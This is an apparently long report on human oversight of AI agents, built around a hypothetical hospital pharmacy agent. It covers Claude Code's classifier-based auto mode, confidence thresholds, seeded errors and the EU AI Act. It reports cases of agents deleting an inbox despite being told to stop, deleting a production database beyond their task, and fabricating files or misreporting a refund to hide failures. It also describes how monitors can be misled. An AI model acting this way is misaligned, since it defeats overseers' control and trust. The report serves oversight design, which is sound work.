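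Other developers instead rely on the plan when they review finished work. Five interviewees in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did this, assuming that the agent had followed the plan. Agents often depart from their plans, according to an analysis of 16,991 programming runs that Felder and colleagues cite. Neither the plan nor the code gets a proper check if one person skims the plan because someone will read the code, and another skims the code because someone approved the plan.

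A plan also omits details that a reviewer would need to spot some errors. One of Felder's interviewees described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's notes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later action. The pharmacist could approve "restart the patient's usual blood thinner" and never see that the agent chose the wrong strength.

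Felder and colleagues built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions separately, so that people can challenge each one. Sixteen developers who tried it commented more on what the software should do and how to test it. They also took longer and felt more in control. The extra time may be worthwhile, but feeling in control is weak evidence of actual control, since Yan's participants felt about equally in control whether they blocked many excessive actions or few.

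Plan approval therefore needs a second checkpoint before irreversible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logs and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones such as deleting data or transferring money. This requires someone to sort the actions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts them by reversibility and impact, and warns that coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones are hard to maintain. In the hospital, an order's category also changes over time, because staff can cancel it only until a nurse gives the drug.

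An approval step can require the person to do more than click. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service in which the person either confirms the agent's proposed action or takes back control to change the details or add information. For insulin, the pharmacist could calculate the dose herself and enter it, and the software could compare it with the agent's.

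### Watching live and inspecting later

If the hospital's orders arrived evenly through the day, a pharmacist watching them live would have less than nine seconds for each. Few people seem to watch agents this closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step.

Live watching also requires a stop control that works. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. A person should be able to pause the agent, revoke its access and restore a safe state without its cooperation. At the hospital, the stop control could be a switch in the pharmacy system that rejects every order from the agent.

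Inspecting a sample afterwards catches few individual errors. A random sample of 200 orders a day would include a harmful one about every five days. Sampling is better at showing that the error rate has changed. At the usual rate, about 2% of daily samples would contain two or more harmful orders. If a faulty update raised the rate to 1%, about 60% would. The 2% and 60% figures assume that the pharmacist recognises every harmful order she reads.

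Better records of what an agent did can speed up checking. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned display of the agent's actions, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. With so few participants, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

### An automated check: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second language model, called the classifier, to review actions before they run. In Anthropic's experiment, this automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules apply first. Some always block an action, some always prompt the user, and some narrow ones allow the action. Most reading and most editing inside the project folder then proceed without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including commands to the operating system and requests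 to outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to mislead the classifier, and the check performed worse when they put the explanations and results back. A version given only the actions missed fewer dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

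Leaving results out of what the classifier sees can hide errors. If the agent cancels a computing job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A hospital check that saw only the doctor's request and the agent's order would likewise miss a dose based on an outdated weight.

By default, the classifier blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion from cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and attempts to switch off automatic tests. It also compares the agent's action with the user's request. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it.

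A user can override many of these blocks by naming the exact action. Anthropic's configuration guide uses the example of telling the agent to overwrite the history of a particular branch. The classifier never approves sending private code or secrets outside trusted systems, even on request. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Administrators can block other actions in the same way.

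Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them. It rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run.

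These rules bring in a person when the classifier repeatedly blocks actions, but not when it allows a dangerous one. At the early version's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 false blocks, so an earlier pause suggests a real problem or a classifier that lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic considers missing information the usual reason.

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally still applies in auto mode. Its engineers acknowledge that the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Such people are probably rare, given the earlier results, but a hospital with ten dangerous orders to review each day could reasonably try to employ one.

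Auto mode usually refuses an action instead of asking about it, which matters because a person may approve an excessive action when asked. In Yan's experiment, 44 people used a check that automatically passed eight required actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% among people who judged all 18 actions, and spent 120 seconds on decisions instead of 142. The check saved some time but did not improve protection, because people approved nearly half of the excessive actions it escalated.

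### Escalating by confidence

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a coordinating program that receives these requests and decides whether to involve a person, since people can review requests badly when they get too many. Auto mode, by contrast, encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so it reduces one kind of escalation while adding another.

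The usual rule sets a threshold τ. The system accepts work if the agent's stated confidence *s* is at least τ and sends it to a person if not. To choose τ, the hospital can compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. If a review costs *k*, the reviewer catches a share *h* of errors, and each catch saves *L*, she should review an order when

$$(1-s)\,h\,L > k$$

This assumes that the confidence figures are accurate. If a review takes half a minute, catches 60% of errors and saves the equivalent of 5,000 minutes per error caught, she should review any order with more than about a one in 6,000 chance of being wrong. That puts the threshold at about 99.98% confidence, which an agent cannot express if it reports confidence in whole percentages.

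Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how well thresholds work on 750 medical audits. Each asked a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems gave an answer and a confidence score. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then the reliability of the whole arrangement is

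$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar accuracy on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to reach 76% reliability, Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. The difference came mainly from how well their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one was 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4. By the formula, about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were right, against 78% for GPT-5.4, even though fewer of GPT-5.4's answers were accepted.

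Across the 16 systems, accuracy and this ability to separate cases were almost unrelated. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu conclude in *Introducing READY* that being right and knowing when to escalate are different skills. Good calibration is not enough for a system to know when to escalate (see the section on testing).

The two percentages are only roughly comparable. Both arrangements exceeded the target, with estimated reliability of 85.6% and 82.8%, partly because the researchers aimed five points above it to allow for bad luck on new cases. Thresholds can also be set only between scores that a system actually gives. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just five different scores and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and separated cases better, but it needed almost twice as much review because it had no suitable threshold.

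Chatrath and colleagues also assumed, without testing any reviewers, that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Under that assumption, no threshold could lift overall reliability above 90%. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if 68% of reviewed cases ended up right, while GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. Better separation therefore reduces both the amount of review and how good the reviewer has to be.

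The hospital needs far better separation than these systems achieved. The next table assumes that confidence scores for right and wrong orders follow bell curves of equal width.

| Chance that a right order scores higher than a wrong one | Harmful orders escalated if the pharmacist reads the least confident 5% | Share of all orders she must read to see 90% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5% | 90% |
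| 0.60 | 10% | 82% |
| 0.68 | 16% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 15% |

At Sonnet 5's level, seeing nine of the ten harmful orders would take about 61 hours of reading a day. Escalation can still supplement other checks, and the orders it selects contain a higher share of errors, which should make them a little easier to catch. On its own, escalation would leave most of the harmful orders unread unless the pharmacist also read most of the good ones.

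### Limits that work without attention

**Undo** gives people more time to correct a mistake, but they still have to notice it. Some effects also lie outside the agent's records. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it had completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but a language model may word the request differently the second time. Before the hospital restarts an agent, it therefore needs a separate record of which orders have already gone out.

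**Delay** keeps an action reversible for longer. The hospital could hold tomorrow morning's orders until midnight so that an automated check can compare them with any new laboratory results. The delay helps only if someone reviews the orders or new information arrives.

**Caps** limit size or rate. A maximum dose stops a tenfold overdose in a single order, and a rate cap limits how many patients one fault can reach:

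$$\text{orders affected} \leq \text{hourly cap} \times \text{hours until someone stops the agent}$$

Suppose a bad update makes the agent choose the wrong strength of blood thinner 30 times an hour, and staff notice after four hours. A cap of five orders an hour would reduce the number of wrong orders from 120 to 20. Reaching the cap would also alert staff, who might find the fault sooner.

**Narrow permissions** stop an agent from doing things its task does not require. According to Wang, Li and Tian, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database in July 2025 because its settings gave it write access to production systems during development work. They also note that permissions tend to widen because users click "always allow" and the software never revokes it.

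A permission rule protects a user who isn't paying attention only if it decides in advance whether the agent may act. The 35 people in Yan's experiment who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and a person had approved 133 of them at the time. Yan recruited some of the group later without random assignment, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable. Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan's language model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, so a plain list of forbidden tools would be safer where practical.

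A **safe state** is the condition a system falls back to when a check fails or someone stops the agent. In a simple example, Claude Code does not run an action without a verdict. A hospital cannot stop everything, because a patient who misses an antibiotic may be harmed. Its safe state might be to block new orders from the agent, continue those a pharmacist has already verified, and have staff write urgent orders by hand.

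### A decision table for the hospital

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for safeguards on an action's stakes, its reversibility and how much freedom the agent has. The table below keeps stakes and reversibility, and adds how much time is available and how visible errors are, because the experiments suggest that both strongly affect what a person can catch. Nobody has tested these recommendations together.

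| Severity | Reversible? | Time before the effect | Would an error show? | Recommended design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Any | Usually | Run inside limits and inspect samples |
| Moderate | Until it takes effect | Hours | Rarely | Delay it, run an automated check with separate information, and have a person read the flags |
| Moderate or high | For a short time | Minutes | Quickly | Watch live, with a stop control outside the agent |
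| High | No | Hours | Rarely | Apply hard limits, then have a person approve each action using separate information |
| High | No | Seconds | Either | Keep the action from the agent, or allow it only inside tested limits with a safe state |

A vitamin order belongs in the first row. The agent can place it using a list of permitted products and doses, and a pharmacist can review a sample of these orders later. She would gain little by approving each one, and the extra approvals could make her less careful with other drugs.

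A blood-pressure tablet due tomorrow belongs in the second. A wrong strength may look normal, but the hospital has hours to check the order. It can hold the order while an automated check compares it with the ward's own record of the patient's weight, kidney results and current medicines. The pharmacist then reads only what the check flags.

Weekly methotrexate needs the protection described in the fourth row, because taking it daily can kill and a daily order looks ordinary. In the earlier scenario, five of the ten harmful orders each day were for weekly drugs that the agent had written as daily. A rule that blocks daily orders for these drugs could stop all five before anyone read them. The pharmacist would then work out the dose herself before approving any remaining order for a weekly drug.

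An order for adrenaline for a patient whose heart has stopped falls in the last row. A remote pharmacist has no time to review the order, so the doctor at the bedside should place it, and the agent should not have permission to do so. The software can still display the standard dose.

Together, these choices would take a pharmacist about four hours a day: five minutes for each of ten weekly-drug orders, two minutes for each of 48 flags, and 100 minutes for a sample. If the rule stopped the five methotrexate-type errors, the check flagged 83% of the other five, and the pharmacist upheld 80% of those flags, about 1.7 harmful orders a day would be missed. Four would be missed if pharmacists spent 83 hours reading everything and caught 60%. But 1.7 a day is still about 12 a week, well above the target of one, so the hospital would also need a better check or a better agent.

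### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

The hospital would now have a rule, a delay, an automated check and a pharmacist. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether layers like these prevent accidents or help cause them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody expects and failures spread before anyone can intervene. A new safety device adds another part that can interact unexpectedly with the rest. In 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

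Scott Sagan, a political scientist, found support for Perrow in the history of American nuclear weapons. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a series of close calls behind an apparently excellent safety record. Sagan later described three ways backups can backfire. One cause can make several backups fail, people can relax because they expect someone else to catch a problem, and an organisation can use its extra safety to take on more risk. All three could happen at the hospital if its check read the same outdated record as the agent, its pharmacist relied on the check, and its managers then let the agent handle chemotherapy orders.

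Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies that did dangerous work with few serious failures. They called these high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly, have people check one another's work, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick emphasised their interest in small failures. In a story he and his co-authors retell, a sailor reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, the crew diverted the ship's aircraft until they found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

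An organisation's safety record cannot settle the argument between Perrow and La Porte. Perrow also expected major accidents to be rare, and after one happens, people can always say that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. La Porte denied claiming that good organisation can prevent every accident. The two schools' disagreement about how backups affect the people who work with them is more useful.

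On that point, Sagan's warning seems to fit an agent's reviewer better. A carrier crew handles many landings a day and sees at once when one goes wrong, while the pharmacist sees few harmful orders and may never hear about the ones she missed. The hospital would have to provide the practice and feedback through training and planted errors. Simple limits, such as a maximum dose, carry less of this risk because they add few new interactions and don't depend on anyone's vigilance.

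Before adding another automated check, the hospital can run it on past orders and count the errors it would have stopped and the alarms it would have raised. That test cannot measure how much less carefully pharmacists would read orders once they knew the check was there.

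## Keeping human review effective and testing it

The hospital has to test its pharmacists during ordinary work to learn how carefully they read once the new check is running. It can also organise their work so that they catch more errors. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, but mostly with students and simulated machines, so nobody knows how much these methods would help people who review AI agents.

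### Shorter turns and spells of manual work

Sharpe and Tyndall cite research on industrial plants suggesting that operators can keep direct control for about 45 minutes before they need more technological support. They mention a similar limit for security surveillance, but the performance of lifeguards in their review declined within ten minutes. How long a reviewer should work without a break evidently depends on the task, so the hospital should compare its pharmacists' catch rates at different times after a break.

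Breaks leave less time for review. If the pharmacist reviews for 45 minutes of each hour and does something else for 15, she reads 720 orders in a shift instead of 960. Unless the hospital hires more reviewers, the breaks increase the number of errors caught only if her catch rate rises by more than a third, for example from 60% to over 80%.

She could spend some of the 15 minutes writing orders by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a similar idea with people who monitored an automated engine display during three 30-minute flight simulations. Participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The researchers then gave the engine task back to some of them for ten minutes. In one group everyone took over the task, and in another only those who had monitored poorly did. After the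 automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed research on automation that hands tasks back and forth in this way. It found limited evidence that the approach helps operators recognise failures and recover from them. Such systems also worked better when they followed the etiquette of a human crew, which might mean announcing a handover before making it.

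### Failures shown in training

Warning people that an aid can fail seems to help much less than letting them see it fail. In a 2008 experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the rest.

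In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. Each group had only about ten people, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. By the aid's second miss, the gap had nearly closed (22% and 18%), apparently because the warning-only group had learned from the first.

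The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid diagnosed the last fault wrongly, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. About a fifth of them had looked at every reading that proved the diagnosis wrong and followed it anyway. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms.

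The hospital's training therefore needs examples of each type of error, such as an outdated weight, a weekly drug written as daily, and an order that the agent reported but never placed. These examples should have some effect, since Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing an aid's failures changes later behaviour more than good experience does.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Both conclusions can hold if training reduces errors without eliminating them. Bahner's students took the test on the same day as the training, so their results don't show how long the benefit lasts, and the hospital would probably need to repeat its training.

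### A judgment before the agent's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing*, or designs that push people to think before they accept an AI's answer. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, clicking a button, or giving their own answer, which they could then revise.

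| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped on the questions the AI got wrong, but people still did much better on them without the AI. Across all questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

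Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that let its pharmacists vote on the screen layout might well choose a less safe one.

If a pharmacist needs two minutes to work out a dose, doing so before seeing the agent's answer would take 333 hours a day for all 10,000 orders. The measure is therefore better suited to a few dangerous drugs, and the five minutes allotted above to each weekly-drug order already include time for it. Recording the pharmacist's first answer also lets the hospital count how often the agent's answer changed a pharmacist's mind for the worse.

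### Evidence from outside the agent

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can miss anything it omits or gets wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, and recommend checking an agent's account against the raw log of its actions. Checking the refunds database would have shown whether the airline agent had issued the $686 refund it reported.

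The hospital's review screen should draw on the ward's own records, as its automated check does. It should also show the order that the pharmacy system received rather than the agent's description of it. These changes take engineering work and add a few seconds to each review. The recommendation is based on known failures, and none of the experiments in this section tested it.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

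Airports have long used seeded errors, which are errors deliberately placed in a reviewer's work to see whether she catches them. *Threat image projection*, which many countries require, inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that the threat was artificial. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners in the United States have to retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard. Detection rose at airports that adopted the system, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the system works now.

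Seeds might also improve detection by making errors less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, and only one raised the detection of rare targets. In the successful test, volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags held a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which half held a target, and gave feedback on each of those bags. The volunteers then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones.

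They also raised more false alarms, so they had mainly become more willing to call a bag dangerous rather than better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. The bursts added 40% to the work, and their effect wears off within a few dozen bags, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Results with professionals were better. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study of newly trained airport screeners whose detection improved during a set of bags with many weapons and stayed better in the next set, where weapons were rare again. The burst also made these screeners better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones.

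Spreading seeds through the work can help too. In one of the probe-trial experiments, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding one seeded display for every three ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another version, where every seed contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. So a hospital that seeded only overdoses could not expect its pharmacists to catch more outdated weights.

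The hospital also couldn't easily match these rates. A pharmacist who reads 960 orders in a shift sees about one harmful order. To make 10% of her orders wrong, the hospital would have to add about 106 seeds, which would take her almost an hour to read. Three seeds a shift would be enough to measure her catch rate over time, but probably too few to raise it much. Seeds could raise it more in a short queue, since five would make up nearly a tenth of a day's flagged orders.

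*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether this extra reading time would be better spent on a second reader. One reader with many seeds found more targets than two readers with the same total workload, but also raised more false alarms and showed no convincing gain in sensitivity.

Caruso and colleagues combined results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, feedback after every item strengthens people's bias towards reporting that nothing is there. This is probably because almost every message confirms that there was nothing to find. The hospital should therefore tell a pharmacist straight away about each seed she caught or missed, but not send her a message for every correct approval.

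### A procedure for the agent's reviewers

The hospital should tell its pharmacists that it uses seeds and what it will do with the results. In the breast-screening experiments, participants knew about the seeds and still changed how they searched. The procedure could be:

1. Collect real errors the agent has made, including those that staff discovered late, and build new orders with the same faults. Have two pharmacists confirm that each seed is wrong and that a careful reader could tell.
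2. Mark each seed in the software where the reviewer can't see the mark, and have the pharmacy system reject every marked order. As a second barrier, keep the seeds in a database with no connection to dispensing.
3. Before the first real use, approve a batch of seeds on purpose and confirm that none reaches a ward.
4. Insert seeds at random times, in the same format as the agent's own orders, and suspend them during emergencies.
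5. Reveal each seed as soon as the pharmacist decides, before she phones a doctor or changes a patient's record. Withdraw it whatever she decided.
6. Match the seeds inserted each day against those withdrawn. If one is unaccounted for, stop seeding until someone finds it.
7. Respond to a low catch rate with breaks, rotation, training or a smaller workload.

The permission-prompt experiment with Claude Code is a simple model for testing human review of a programming agent. The experimenters changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

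### What 45 out of 60 tells the hospital

Suppose the pharmacist catches 45 of 60 seeds, or 75%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat h + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *ĥ* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96. This gives about 63% to 84%. At three seeds a shift, it would take 20 shifts to collect the data, and the interval would still be too wide to separate a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 290 seeds, so the hospital should pool results across its pharmacists before it compares individuals.

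The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she stopped 15 real harmful orders in the same 20 shifts, there were probably about 15 / 0.75 = 20 in total, so she missed about five. The interval for the catch rate gives a total between about 18 and 24. This range doesn't account for random variation in the number she stopped.

This assumes that she catches seeds and real errors at the same rate. Suppose she caught 38 of 40 seeds that were plain overdoses (95%) but only seven of 20 that were outdated weights (35%). If outdated weights cause 80% of the agent's real errors and plain overdoses make up the rest, her expected catch rate on real errors is only 47%. The hospital should weight her catch rate for each type by that type's share of real errors, as far as the shares are known. Seeds cannot measure how well she catches types of error that nobody has thought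 of.

Seeds that look artificial inflate the measured catch rate. If an odd patient number revealed that 20 of the 60 were seeds, and she caught all of those, she caught only 25 of the other 40, or 62.5%. The hospital can check for this by occasionally asking pharmacists to guess whether an order they rejected was a seed. If they can usually tell, the hospital needs to make the seeds more realistic. Pharmacists may also read more carefully because they know about the seeds, in which case the measured rate would no longer apply if the hospital stopped using them.

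### What else to record

Approval and override rates are easy to collect but are poor measures of safety. Suppose two pharmacists each review 10,000 orders, ten of them harmful, and each overrides 50. One stops nine harmful orders and the other stops one. Both have an approval rate of 99.5%, but their catch rates are 90% and 10%. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped objecting.

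| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that proved right | Whether objections are worth the delay | It leaves out wrong orders that she approved |
| Review time per case | Rushed reading, especially if hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Experts can be fast, and people can leave a case open without reading it |
| Time to detection | How long an error can do harm | Errors that nobody has found yet are missing from the average |

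Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording whether a reviewer asks for more evidence when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop working once people have a reason to improve their score. A pharmacist who knows the hospital times her reviews can wait before clicking. Seeds are harder to game, provided she can't recognise them.

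Organizations should keep a detailed record of how long errors take to detect. Suppose the hospital's agent files a false side-effect report with the drug regulator. Staff notice it a month later, and they take another month to tell the regulator.

A simple count would record this as a detected error. The hospital should instead log when an error happened, when somebody noticed it, when the agent stopped making it, and when the people affected were told. These times would show how much of the two-month delay came from slow monitoring and how much from slow disclosure. If a faulty update caused five harmful orders a day, noticing it after two months instead of one day would mean about 300 harmful orders instead of five.

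### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents lose the attention, knowledge and critical judgment that supervision requires. If developers train agents on those people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that weaken scrutiny further.

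Besides the measures above, they propose prompts at high-stakes moments, such as asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. They would have different people use the agent and approve its work, so that the reviewer gains nothing from approving it. They want employers to drop output targets that discourage careful checking and to have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They recommend combining these measures, and point out that breaks, seeds and separate roles keep working even when the reviewer's judgment is failing.

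Much of the older evidence supports them. Bainbridge described the loss of skill among plant operators, and Bailey's participants got worse at monitoring demanding displays as they gained experience. Mitchell and colleagues add reports from developers who find reviewing an agent's code stultifying, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the essay writers were using AI to do a task, not checking its work for errors, and brain connectivity is a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer catches.

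Some evidence suggests that people can instead get better at catching errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more silent defects once they had seen how their first solutions performed. In Bahner's study, students who had been warned improved sharply after one failure. Both groups found out about mistakes, but reviewers of real agents often don't. A short break can also largely reverse fatigue within a session, so such fatigue is different from a lasting loss of skill.

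The claim is therefore plausible for people who approve an agent's work for months without feedback or practice, but unproven as a general rule. The hospital could test it by randomly assigning some pharmacists to review the agent's work for six months and others to keep writing orders by hand, and giving both groups the same set of seeded orders before and after.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents change faster than people can learn their weaknesses, which is a fair point, although it would apply less to a hospital that kept the same version of an agent for a year.

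### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

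Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not achieve much. Bahner's students knew that their aid could fail, yet 80% of those who received only the warning overlooked its first miss. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

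Under amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. If the hospital's agent counts as a medical device, the 2028 date would probably apply to it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, is the best-known criticism of rules like this. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Requiring it anyway can legitimise a flawed system, because it gives a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the human reviewer. A pharmacist who signs 960 orders a shift could easily be blamed in this way.

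The law can require evidence that oversight works. Under a similar proposal by Green, agencies would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject their case. Before letting the agent handle any new kind of order, the hospital could provide evidence such as its catch rate on seeded errors, broken down by error type and with uncertainty intervals.

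Such a test meets Green's first objection because it would expose reviewers who can't do the job. It meets the second only if a bad result can stop the agent. If a hospital found that its reviewers caught 35% of errors involving outdated weights and carried on as before, its patients would be no safer.

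## Aircraft and automated cars

The hospital's problem has existed for longer in airliners and self-driving cars, and with greater consequences. The target in aviation is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate by testing. To deal with the errors that remain in automated driving, some carmakers have a person watch the car all the time, and others build a car that can stop safely by itself.

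### Aviation's layers of protection

An airliner's automatic systems have narrow jobs. An autopilot holds an altitude, a course and a speed, so engineers can specify what it should do and analyse how it could fail. It also disconnects when it lacks the data it needs. The hospital's agent has a much wider job that nobody can fully specify.

American and European rules for large airliners do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so critical systems have backups. Because identical backups would share design faults, manufacturers make some of them dissimilar. The Airbus A330, for example, has three primary and two secondary flight-control computers, with different hardware and software.

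Backups let engineers claim a very low failure rate without observing it. Three speed sensors that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. As with software versions that vote on an output, that figure holds only if the sensors fail independently, but ice can block all three at once.

The crew adds another layer of protection, since one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and can take over. Pilots rehearse failures in simulators and must make enough recent take-offs and landings to stay qualified. They also report mistakes and near misses. In the United States, they can do this confidentially through NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. These reports can prevent deaths by revealing faults early, if someone acts on them.

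### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the plane was cruising calmly at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. Then ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

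| Time | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | A continuous stall warning begins. The flying copilot keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
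| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end |

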